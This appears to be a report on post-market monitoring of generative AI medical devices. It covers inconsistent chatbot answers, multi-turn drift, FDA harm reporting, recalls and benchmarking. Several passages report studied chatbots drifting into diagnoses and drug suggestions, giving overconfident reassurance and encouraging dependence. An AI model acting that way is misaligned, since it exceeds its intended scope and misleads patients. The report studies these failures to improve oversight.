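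Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, used 107 real cancer cases, mostly of the bile ducts and pancreas, that specialists had discussed at a South Korean hospital. They gave the same written summary of each case to four chatbots, four times each in separate sessions. Each chatbot had to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further evaluation. The researchers then counted how often the later answers differed from the first:

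| Model | Later answers that differed from the first | First answer matched the specialists | Most common answer matched the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 48.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 72.9% | 69.3% |

The last column leaves out the few cases in which a model had no single most common answer. GPT-4o ranked first when the researchers judged the models by their first answers, but Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when they used each model's most common answers. A company that ran this test once to choose a model might have chosen differently after running it four times.

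These figures probably overstate what a careful device maker would see. Jo and colleagues used the public apps, which do not let users set the temperature, and the GPT-5.2 app could send a question to either of two variants of the model without notifying the user. The cases were also hard enough that specialists may reasonably disagree on them.

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) deliberately wrote four short hospital cases with no agreed right answer and put each one to six models five times. Some models gave the opposite recommendation in two of the five runs, for example on whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. But OpenEvidence, a product specializing in medical literature, gave the same recommendation in every run of all four cases. Five runs are too few to rank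 the models reliably. The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* reports a similarly wide range of consistency. In one breast cancer study, only 32 percent of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when researchers repeated the question, while in a head and neck cancer study Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time.

Answers vary much less when the question has a fixed set of options and the temperature is low. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), small models answered the same questions three times at a temperature of 0.1, and their answers agreed at least 99 percent of the time. Consistency is harder to judge in free text. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that small models almost always changed their wording between runs, even at low temperature,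 but that the similarity in meaning stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. These scores suggest that the general content is stable, but they are weaker evidence that a dose stays the same, because two replies that differ in a single number may still score high.

Consistent answers are also not necessarily accurate. Shyr and colleagues ran three models 100 times with each of five prompts on 518 medical exam questions and 90 rare-disease cases, producing 912,000 responses. Repeatability did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy. Responses varied less on the rare-disease cases than on the exam questions, so a maker can't assume the easy cases are the stable ones.

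### The same facts in different words

Two patients with the same problem rarely describe it the same way. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested whether the wording matters by having GPT-4o rewrite clinical cases. Some versions changed or removed the patient's gender, and others made the description more colorful or more uncertain. Five models then judged whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The study covered 6,232 scenarios, including the originals and the rewrites, and ten physicians judged 2,454 of them.

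GPT-4o was right on 91.7 percent of the original cases and the physicians on 90.5 percent. When the cases were rewritten to make the patient's language more colorful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points. A rewrite might have changed something medically relevant, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. The models' accuracy still fell, by between 1.3 points (MedGemma-27B) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B), while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

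The researchers had selected cases on which physicians were stable, so the comparison with physicians is less informative than it looks. The models' losses are more informative. Gourabathina and colleagues took the majority answer from three runs, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain most of these losses. However, all five models are older, and newer models may handle tone better.

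A maker that compares only total scores can also miss a large effect of how questions are worded. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) covers four AI systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions produced no detectable change in accuracy, yet the systems answered between 8 and 23 percent of them differently. Some answers must have become right as others became wrong.

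Giving the model reliable documents does not remove the problem. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 6,614 pairs of questions, giving them the same evidence from clinical trials and varying features such as positive or negative framing. The framing alone could shift a model's account of what the evidence showed. Even if the insulin chatbot looked up dosing guidelines perfectly, a patient who asks "It's safe to double my dose, right?" might get a different answer from one who asks whether doubling it is dangerous.

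### What happens as a conversation continues

Many medical tests of language models consist of single questions, but patients ask follow-ups. For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected conversations from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public's questions. They gave five models the patients' questions from 238 of these conversations, in order, and GPT-4o graded the replies against the physicians' answers. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the third. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 72.3 to 47.3.

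Munnangi and Savage concluded that the models did worse on follow-up questions mostly because those questions were harder, not because earlier mistakes misled them. When they replaced each model's earlier replies with the physicians' own, only Claude Haiku improved significantly, and GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, to 50.0. GPT-5 was wrong 38.6 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3 percent after a correct one, but this may also partly reflect that some patients' problems are difficult throughout. Whatever the cause, a test made up of opening questions would have overestimated how well these models handle a whole conversation.

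Over a long conversation, a model can also move from giving information to telling the user what to do. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI systems that support family caregivers, describes a typical pattern in which the model starts with general education about stress, uses diagnostic language such as "this sounds like depression" around the tenth turn, and suggests particular drugs by the fifteenth. *TAF-MED* (2026) found that a safe first reply to a question about medication did not guarantee safe replies once the user persisted. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models became less committed to their first diagnosis as users kept raising alternatives.

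Chatbots can fail in ways other than drifting toward treatment advice, and in some settings these other failures may be the main danger. In the mental health conversations studied in *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), the most frequent failures were overconfident reassurance, slipping out of a professional role and encouraging the user to depend on the chatbot. A maker that tested only for unauthorized medical instructions would miss all three.

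Real conversations may also be much shorter than these tests. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analyzes a chatbot that patients could use before medical appointments. The records cover 1,192 exchanges across 956 visits, or about 1.2 per visit, so few of those patients could have reached a tenth turn. But the chatbot usually raised topics such as treatments before the patient did, so a product like that could give an instruction in its first reply. Gradual drift matters more for devices that people talk to for weeks, such as the therapy device the advisory committee discussed in 2025.

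### Patients and products that differ from the test

The people who use a device may communicate differently from those in its test set, even if they have the same medical problems. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 diagnostic cases into conversations between one model acting as the doctor and another acting as the patient. It kept the medical facts fixed and varied the patient's education, emotional tone, command of the language and occupation. Diagnostic accuracy differed by 7 to 8 points between the lowest and highest education levels.

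The format of the test had an even larger effect. When the 15 models received the full case record, their diagnostic accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points higher than when they had to question the patient. GPT-4o diagnosed 67 percent of cases correctly with the full record and 32 percent when it had to ask questions. A maker that tested its chatbot on complete case descriptions could therefore get a score that is a poor guide to how it performs with patients who leave out half of the relevant facts. But the patients were simulated, and real people may be easier or harder to question, so the exact gaps may differ for a real device.

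The product may also differ from the tested system. Researchers usually test models through an API, an interface that lets software send questions automatically, while the public uses an app. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, asked GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 the same 50 health questions three times through each route. With GPT-5.3, replies in the ChatGPT app were longer (377 words on average, against 268 through the API), and 98 percent of them invited the user to continue, against 71 percent through the API. With GPT-5.4, replies through the API invited the user to continue more often than those in the app.

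The medical content differed less. For GPT-5.3, the overlap in medical concepts between two replies was 0.615 when they came from different routes and 0.653 when they came from the same route, where 1 means identical. Most of the variation was therefore present even when Pu and colleagues repeated a question through the same route. The differences in style still support the FDA's preference for testing the finished product, because length and follow-up questions affect what a patient understands and does next. The researchers also left out medical records, memory and earlier conversation, which normal use can include. Each of these would add combinations that a maker could not test completely before sale.

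### Would locking the model be enough?

A device maker might answer that most of these problems disappear if the model is locked, meaning that it does not continue to learn while people use it. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorized any AI device with an unlocked model. If the maker also fixes the prompt, the temperature, the software version and the documents the model can look up, the device on sale would be the same as the one it tested. On this view, the device needs no more monitoring than any other AI device.

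The argument has some force. The near-perfect agreement on multiple-choice questions shows how stable a model can be under controlled settings. Locking also prevents the kind of change that Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou documented in 2023, when the models behind ChatGPT gave noticeably different answers in June than they had in March. But it deals with only some of the causes of uncertainty:

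| Cause | What remains after locking the model and its settings |
|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Nothing, if the maker can set the temperature to zero or fix the random draw |
| Hardware and batching | Small differences, unless the server gives the same result whatever the batch |
| Untested inputs | The whole problem |
| Different wording | Each wording may get a stable answer, but two wordings can still get different ones |
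| Long conversations | The whole problem |
| Patients unlike those in the test | The whole problem, and it may grow as the users change |

Even the first row depends on the supplier. Munnangi and Savage set the temperature to zero for the other four models but had to run GPT-5 at 1, because it did not support deterministic decoding. A maker that runs an open model on its own servers has more control. Freezing the documents the device uses also helps. When Pu and colleagues repeated a question to GPT-5.4 with web search on, two replies shared only about 17 or 18 percent of the web pages they cited. But frozen dosing guidelines will eventually go out of date, and the device would still follow them.

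Untested inputs and unfamiliar patients affect conventional AI too, which suggests that the case for monitoring is not unique to generative AI. Software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays may be used on patients unlike those in its maker's tests, and its performance can drift without any change to the code. But a wider range of things can go wrong with generative AI. The X-ray software takes one kind of image and gives one of a few results, while a chatbot can give advice that its maker never intended. The FDA uses the example of an app that tells people about known interactions between herbs and drugs. If the app used generative AI without enough controls, it might direct someone to a different combination as treatment.

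The locked-model argument is therefore strongest for narrow devices like UpDoc, with its fixed dosing rules, and much weaker for the insulin chatbot.

Locking would still make such a chatbot easier to monitor. If a patient reported a dangerous dose, the maker could rerun the conversation and have a good chance of reproducing the error. Rerunning the original tests on a fully locked device should give nearly the same scores each time, so the maker would learn more from new conversations with real patients.

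## What evidence from real use can be collected, and what do today's reports miss?

Device makers have records of the conversations, while hospitals, insurers and patients know what happened afterward. The FDA's current system collects a small part of this information, mainly through reports that people file when they suspect a device caused harm.

An invented case helps show where the evidence goes. One Friday evening, a woman with type 2 diabetes tells the insulin chatbot that her glucose is 340, she has vomited twice and her stomach hurts. These can be signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood that can be fatal without hospital treatment. The chatbot replies that a stomach bug often raises glucose, adds four units to her evening dose, and suggests she drink water and check again in the morning. On Saturday night an ambulance takes her to a hospital, where she spends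 two days in intensive care and recovers.

### Who has to report harm

According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a device maker has 30 calendar days to report after it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

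Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient centers must report a death that they suspect involved a device to both the FDA and the maker within ten working days. They have the same deadline for reporting a serious injury, but that report goes to the maker, or to the FDA if they don't know who the maker is. They do not have to report malfunctions, and physicians' offices are exempt from all these requirements. Clinicians, patients and caregivers can report voluntarily, as RAPS explains. The FDA also receives reports through MedSun, a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that work with the agency to spot problems.

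The public can search these reports in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. In 2026 the FDA launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, and planned to move device reports into it in May. Chen (2026), a device consultant, wrote in June that the move had taken place. The FDA intends the new system to make the data more consistent, but facts that nobody reported will still be missing.

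All the mandatory reporting deadlines start when someone becomes aware of an event. The doctors who treat the woman on Saturday see a well-known complication of diabetes and have no particular reason to ask about a chatbot. Neither they nor the maker would therefore report anything.

That could change if she complained. The maker must evaluate every complaint to decide whether to report it, and the FDA defines a complaint as any written, electronic or spoken allegation that a device is deficient in, for example, its safety or performance. If the woman told the chatbot a week later that its advice had nearly killed her, her message would seem to meet that definition. A maker that never reads the chatbot's conversations could therefore have complaints it has not evaluated.

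### Why a wrong answer may not look like a malfunction

Under the FDA's definition, a device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications or perform as intended. An infusion pump that delivers twice the set dose has plainly malfunctioned. The chatbot's error is harder to notice because its reply was fluent, of ordinary length, and accurate about stomach bugs. It missed what the three symptoms could mean together, and noticing that takes medical knowledge.

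Some errors show up only across many cases. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80 percent. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, since it also implied a 20 percent chance of that. But if it gives the same 80 percent to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with the device. A system that collects reports about one patient at a time would miss this.

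People also have little reason to report a device that is merely unhelpful. Babic and colleagues imagine emergency doctors who find that a triage tool doesn't improve their work. The doctors would probably ignore it, and neither they nor the maker would report it.

### What reports about AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE for reports from 2010 to 2023 on FDA-cleared AI devices. Their final data set covered 823 devices and 943 reports. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone together accounted for 63 percent of the reports. The researchers warn against concluding that these two products are worse than others, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

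Reporters labeled 91 percent of the events as malfunctions, compared with 77 percent for devices without AI. They labeled two events as deaths. Both involved users of the glucose meter, and neither report attributed the death to the meter.

Many reports lacked basic facts. None gave the location of the event, although about 90 percent of reports on all devices lack this too. Other gaps were larger for AI devices than for devices in general:

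| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

One of the reports resembles the Friday case. A hospital patient had a negative heart-scan analysis, then developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result was wrong. The maker traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software. The mistake reached MAUDE because a later test contradicted a result already on file. The chatbot's advice is not in any hospital's files, so no test could contradict it in the same way.

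Newer counts are larger but no easier to interpret. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 alleged that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed one event. The FDA relies heavily on such reviews by manufacturers. Babic and colleagues want independent investigators to examine deaths and serious injuries before the reports are submitted.

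Lyell and colleagues (2023) examined 266 reports on devices with machine learning. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarizes the results: 16 percent of the reports described actual harm and 4 percent described near misses. If MedTech Dive is right that no regulated generative AI device was on sale as of September 2026, all these studies are about older kinds of AI. Reports on a chatbot might well be less complete, since many would have to come from patients at home.

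### What recalls add

A recall can be a correction or a removal, so a software fix may count as a recall. Three studies have counted recalls of AI devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added MAUDE reports and safety notices that makers issued in 18 European countries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) looked mainly at what makers disclosed at clearance.

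| Study | Devices covered | With adverse event reports | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Cleared September 1995 to July 2023 | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | 950, with recalls up to November 2024 | Not counted | 60 (6.3%) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903, authorized November 1995 to August 2024 | 52 (5.8%) | 43 (4.8%) |

Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events for their 60 devices. Each event pairs a recall number with a device, so one fault in a product family could appear several times. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. About 43 percent came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

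Lin and colleagues found that AI devices had lower rates of recalls and adverse events than other 510(k) devices. This could be true even if makers recall AI devices sooner when they do recall them. A low rate of reports is also weak evidence that the devices are safe, because many errors go unrecognized.

Two of the studies link recalls to limited clinical evidence. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. The gap narrowed when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device features, and the adjusted estimates are compatible with no difference.

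Reports also often fail to warn of a recall. In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE and no European safety notice. MAUDE had reports on 14 of the others, and European notices covered the remaining seven. Some of those notices may be the European part of the same recall, so not all of them would have given early warning. A regulator relying on MAUDE alone would have found nothing on two-thirds of the recalled AI devices.

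### Would new report categories help?

In its 2025 letter, the American Hospital Association objects that the reporting form has categories only for malfunction, injury and death. It suggests adding categories for algorithmic stability and for a shift between the data used to train a device and the population it now serves.

Babic and colleagues describe algorithmic stability as giving similar outputs for similar patients. If the chatbot sent one vomiting patient to the hospital and told another with the same readings to wait, it would be unstable. The new category would let a hospital record this, but the hospital would have to notice it first, and a nurse who saw only one of the two patients could not. Shifts in population are even harder for a hospital to report, because the maker has the training data needed for comparison.

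For this reason, Babic and colleagues propose that each maker report every three months on significant updates to its training data and changes in how people use the device. The maker would also compare pairs of similar patients to look for instability. This seems more likely to produce useful information than an extra box on the form, though makers would be looking for faults in their own products.

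Reports on the existing form could also include more detail. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want incident reports to include the software version, the input, the output, what the user did with it and, where possible, the number of times people had used the device. The version matters because 45 percent of the FDA-authorized radiology AI devices in a 2026 analysis they cite had received software updates. Someone reading a report that says only "insulin chatbot" could not tell which prompt or model had produced the advice.

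### Following the missed emergency through other sources

Makers could also use information already collected for other purposes. The table shows what each source would probably contain about the woman's case. The delays are rough estimates, and those for outside sources assume that whoever holds the data agrees to share it.

| Source | What it would contain | When the maker could see it |
|---|---|---|
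| Conversation log | The whole exchange, with no sign of the hospital stay | Immediately |
| Clinician overrides and edits | Nothing, because no clinician saw the reply | Minutes to days, for devices that clinicians use |
| User feedback | Possibly a good rating, since the reply was reassuring | Minutes |
| Hospital health record | Ketoacidosis, test results and treatment, probably without the chatbot | Days to months |
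| Diabetes registry | One admission for ketoacidosis, if her clinic takes part | Months to a year |
| Insurance claims | Bills for an ambulance and intensive care, with a code for ketoacidosis | Months |

The sources that a maker can see quickly describe the conversation, and the slower ones describe the harm. None of them contains both.

### Logs, edits and ratings

A log can record what the device did, including every word and the versions of the prompt and model, and it gives the maker a count of uses. A clinician who read the Friday exchange would recognize the danger, but someone would first have to pick it out of thousands of others. The log also omits whatever the patient didn't type, and it doesn't show whether she took the extra insulin. Her log has no entries after Friday, which could mean that she is in the hospital or that she has lost interest in the app. When a patient stops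 writing after a message about vomiting, the maker could at least treat that as a reason to check on them.

Overrides and edits, such as a radiologist's changes to a draft report, measure how often clinicians disagree with a device, but many edits only change the style. Acceptance is also weak evidence that an output was correct. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), which Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe, 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases, and advice from a systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this loss.

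How often clinicians accept a device's recommendations can be a misleading measure of its quality. Agweyu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that advised clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and that 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. A maker that treated acceptance as a sign of quality would have counted more than half of the harmful recommendations as successes. A fall in acceptance can also mislead, because clinicians respond to fewer alerts when they see the same ones repeatedly.

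User ratings measure satisfaction and the errors that users recognize. Medical Device Network (2025) reports that researchers in Dresden and Oxford have proposed building mandatory feedback into the interfaces of AI health tools. Compulsory questions would bring in more answers, but the woman couldn't have reported the bad advice on Friday night because she didn't know it was wrong. Asking her two days later whether she had needed urgent care would be more informative, though the patients who fared worst would be the least likely to answer.

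### Health records, registries and claims

Health records contain diagnoses, test results and treatments, and are the most detailed account of what happened to a patient. They cover only people who sought care, and often only the care that one hospital or network provided. They can also contain errors that affect some groups more than others. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, miss low oxygen more often in Black patients, so a chatbot that correctly suspected low oxygen might look wrong when checked against the record.

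Records are a less independent check on AI once it helps to write them. In the Kenyan clinics, the final notes in 67 of the harmful cases contained the model's advice, so comparing the two later would have shown agreement.

A registry collects the same facts about every enrolled patient with a particular condition or device, so it is well suited to following people for years. Heart valve registries work because a hospital records which valve it implants. Using a chatbot involves no such procedure, and a diabetes registry is unlikely to have a field for it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin call for registries of safety events associated with AI. These would have the right fields but would still depend on someone suspecting that the AI was involved.

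Insurance claims record billed care. They would show the woman's admission even if the ambulance took her to a hospital her doctor never deals with. But they contain few clinical details, usually do not identify the device involved, and leave out care that no insurer paid for. Spending is also a poor measure of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that an algorithm that used health spending to estimate medical need systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. A maker that judged harm by the cost of later care could repeat this mistake.

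To connect Friday's advice with Saturday's admission, someone would have to match the log with a hospital record or insurance claim for the same person. The maker would need to know who the patient is, have her permission or another legal basis, and reach an agreement with the hospital or insurer. Patients who agree to matching may differ from those who refuse, so the results might not apply to all users.

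### When the right answer comes late or never

Even matched data can make a device look better than it is. Suppose 50 of the chatbot's users describe true emergencies in a year, and it tells 40 to go to the hospital and 10 to stay home. The hospital visits confirm that the 40 were emergencies. Of the 10 told to stay home, four later go to a hospital that shares data with the maker. The other six go elsewhere, recover without care or die at home. The maker's data would show that the chatbot caught 40 of 44 emergencies, or 91 percent, but the true figure is 40 of 50, or 80 percent.

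This happens because patients the chatbot sends to the hospital get diagnostic tests, while many of those it reassures do not. The maker could reduce the bias by following up a random sample of the patients the chatbot told to stay home, including those who never complained.

### When the advice changes the outcome

Following good advice can remove the evidence that it was needed. If the chatbot warns a patient that her glucose is about to fall too low, she may eat something, and her glucose stays normal. A simple comparison of warnings with outcomes would count this as a false alarm, so the chatbot would appear worse the more often patients followed such warnings.

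One remedy is to compare patients who use a device with similar patients who don't. After the review of the Kenyan encounters, Agweyu and colleagues ran a trial with 9,691 patients that assigned the tool by cluster rather than by patient. They found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and no serious adverse events that they judged related to the tool.

These results do not contradict the earlier review's finding of harmful recommendations. That review also found 118 encounters in which the tool fully removed an existing risk, so benefits may have offset harms. Clinicians may have ignored some of the bad advice, and some of it may have had no effect within 14 days. The trial could also have missed rare injuries. Even if all 9,691 patients had used the tool, finding no related serious events would rule out only a rate above about 1 in 3,200.

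### When nobody knows the number of uses

Calculating a rate from a count of reports requires knowing how often people used the device. One example from the Reuters investigation is TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before the company added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterward, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and of injuries to at least 10 people.

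The reports alone cannot show whether the rate of injury rose, because they do not include the number of operations that used TruDi in each period. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Two patients who had strokes have sued. TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the device caused the injuries and that the reports show only that it was in use when something went wrong.

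A chatbot's maker would have the number of uses in its logs, but it would have to decide what to count. If reviewers found 10 dangerous replies in a month, the same data might give a rate of 1 in 10,000 replies, 1 in 2,000 conversations or 1 in 400 patients. A maker free to choose afterward would be tempted to publish the rate per reply, though the rate per patient is probably closest to what a patient wants to know.

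### Private information in transcripts

Conversation logs are the only source that records the error itself, but they are the most intrusive because patients tell chatbots about their drinking, their pregnancies and their relatives' illnesses, often in more detail than they would enter on a form.

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It allows a hospital to give a device maker patient information for reporting harm and for postmarket surveillance. A maker that sells a chatbot directly to patients may fall outside HIPAA. Consumer protection rules and state laws would then govern what it does with the conversations. The same conversation could therefore be protected differently depending on whether a clinic or the patient signed up for the product.

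Removing names does not solve the problem. One method that HIPAA accepts requires a company to remove 18 kinds of identifier, which is easy for a column of phone numbers but hard for free text. A patient who mentions driving the only school bus in her town has identified herself without giving a name. The method also removes all dates except the year, so the remaining data wouldn't show that the woman's admission came a day after the advice unless someone had first converted the dates to intervals.

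Another way to share data is to use synthetic conversations, which are computer-generated to resemble real ones. Research that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite suggests that an outsider may still be able to tell whether a particular person's record was used to make partly synthetic data, but that fully synthetic data carries little of this risk. However, a fully synthetic conversation can't show whether the advice did harm, because there is no real patient to follow up.

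### What the FDA expects of real-world evidence

*Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices*, which the FDA first issued in 2017 and revised in December 2025, explains when the agency will rely on data from ordinary care. It covers health records, insurance claims, registries and data from devices themselves, and it applies to decisions made before and after a device goes on sale. It does not lower the standard of evidence for authorizing a device.

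The FDA judges such data by relevance and reliability. Data are relevant if they cover the right patients, their use of the device, the outcomes being studied and other facts that could explain those outcomes, and if the follow-up is long enough. They are reliable if the people who collected them used consistent definitions, checked for errors and can trace each item to its source. The agency also wants a company to write its study plan before analyzing the data, so that the company can't pick the most favorable result.

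The chatbot's log would do well on reliability, because software records each word as it appears, but it would fail on relevance for any question about injuries. Claims would capture the admissions but not the use of the chatbot. To use either source to show the FDA that its product was safe, a maker would first have to match the two.

Matched data may become somewhat easier to get. In December 2025 the FDA said it would no longer always require companies to include identifiable data about each patient when they submit real-world evidence. A maker might be able to rely on a registry or insurer that analyzes its own records and shares only the results. The registry or insurer would still need a list of the people who had used the chatbot, and the FDA would be less able to check individual cases such as the woman's.

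## How would repeated benchmarking and clinician review work?

Repeated benchmarking and clinician review, two of the monitoring methods the FDA describes, avoid the problem of matching conversations to hospital records. To repeat a benchmark, the maker needs only the device and a set of test cases. For clinician review, it needs clinicians to read conversations it already has. Neither method shows what happened to a patient afterward, but a maker could start both on the first day of sale.

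### Examining a device the way medicine examines doctors

The FDA says its approach to premarket evaluation is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed," according to Eglovitch. The comparison also suits monitoring, because doctors often have to renew their certification long after their first exams. Innolitics reports that the agency cites three recent papers that develop the comparison.

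Bakul Patel, a Google executive who used to run digital health at the FDA, and David Blumenthal of Harvard published one proposal in *JAMA Health Forum*. Craven (2026) describes it in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*. A product would take certification exams, work under expert clinicians as a medical resident does, and be retrained and recertified over time. Patel and Blumenthal would treat clinical generative AI as "a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device." The FDA could run the system, or a new public-private board could certify products and withdraw certification.

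Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel set out a more detailed plan in a *JAMA* paper on autonomous clinical AI. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, with the example of an AI system that provides primary care at a rural clinic. The system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would receive a license for defined tasks in that setting, which it would have to renew every year or two.

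The third paper, by Oscar Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025), is about AI agents. *Researchers present regulatory solutions for safe implementation of AI in medicine*, from their institute, EKFZ for Digital Health, describes a growing mismatch between what these agents can do and the device rules in the United States and Europe. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Agents*, one long-term solution Freyer and colleagues raise is to grant an agent autonomy only after structured training and a record of safe performance.

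The FDA borrows the exam, the supervised practice and the periodic re-examination, but it does not propose a license that expires. Under Bergman's plan, a system that failed its renewal would lose the right to practice, whereas a device maker whose product failed re-benchmarking would keep its authorization unless the FDA acted.

The comparison with doctors also has limits. An exam can sample a small part of medicine because a person who answers those questions well usually has many other abilities that the exam doesn't test. A good score is weaker evidence of other abilities in a language model, which may diagnose well from a full record but do much worse when it has to question the patient, as GPT-4o did. And while a doctor's mistaken belief about insulin affects her own patients, the same error in a chatbot could affect everyone who asks the question.

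### The ten elements of the exam

The FDA lists ten elements a benchmark might cover, and the maker would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The table summarizes the elements from Innolitics' account and adds an invented test of the insulin chatbot for each.

| Element | What the tests would look for | Example for the insulin chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Timely escalation, without false reassurance or needless alarm | A patient with high glucose mentions vomiting three messages later |
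| Staying within scope | Resistance to trickery, emotional pressure and gradual drift, without refusing proper requests | A patient pleads for advice on opioid doses |
| Expressing uncertainty | No false confidence, and deferral to a clinician when appropriate | A question on which guidelines disagree |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients | A patient with kidney disease |
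| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, without settling on an answer too early | "My sugar is high," with no number |
| Working with numbers | Correct doses and units, and detection of implausible values | A reading of 10 in mmol/L, which is about 180 in mg/dL |
| Communication | Clear and empathetic language that doesn't pressure the patient or invite blind trust | A patient who reads with difficulty |
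| Robustness | Stable performance across repeated runs, rewording and long conversations | The same message sent ten times |
| Performance across groups | Similar results across demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels | The same facts in several dialects |
| Agentic skills | Safe planning, recognition of failed tools, and human approval before irreversible steps | A version that can order insulin from a pharmacy |

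### Running the exam again

Before the first test, the maker would write down its methods and passing scores. The FDA also wants scoring rubrics based on clinical guidelines or validated by experts. For the insulin chatbot, the maker might use 2,000 cases, 500 of them emergencies, and require the chatbot to send at least 96 percent of the emergency patients for urgent care. The maker might set separate limits for needless referrals and dose calculation errors.

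Separate limits matter because a dangerous change can barely affect the overall score. If the chatbot went from handling 99 percent of the emergencies correctly to 89 percent, it would get 50 more cases wrong, but its score on the full test would fall by only 2.5 points.

The maker also has to allow for chance. Suppose the chatbot handles 98 percent of emergencies correctly in the long run, and each test uses 500 new ones. With a passing score of 98 percent, the chatbot would fail about four tests in ten by chance alone. A passing score of 96 percent would make these false alarms rare, but the maker would be slower to notice a small decline.

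The maker would then run the cases through the finished product, not the foundation model alone. It should also keep every answer so that it can see which answers changed and regrade old ones if the rubric turns out to be wrong.

How often to repeat the benchmark is an open question. If 100,000 conversations take place each month, a fault that appears just after a quarterly test could affect 300,000 conversations before the next one. With nightly tests, it could affect about 3,300. But clinicians cannot grade 2,000 written answers every night, so frequent testing would need an automated grader or questions that ordinary software can mark. A maker could use software to check doses and emergency referrals nightly, and have clinicians grade the full test twice a year. It would also retest after an update.

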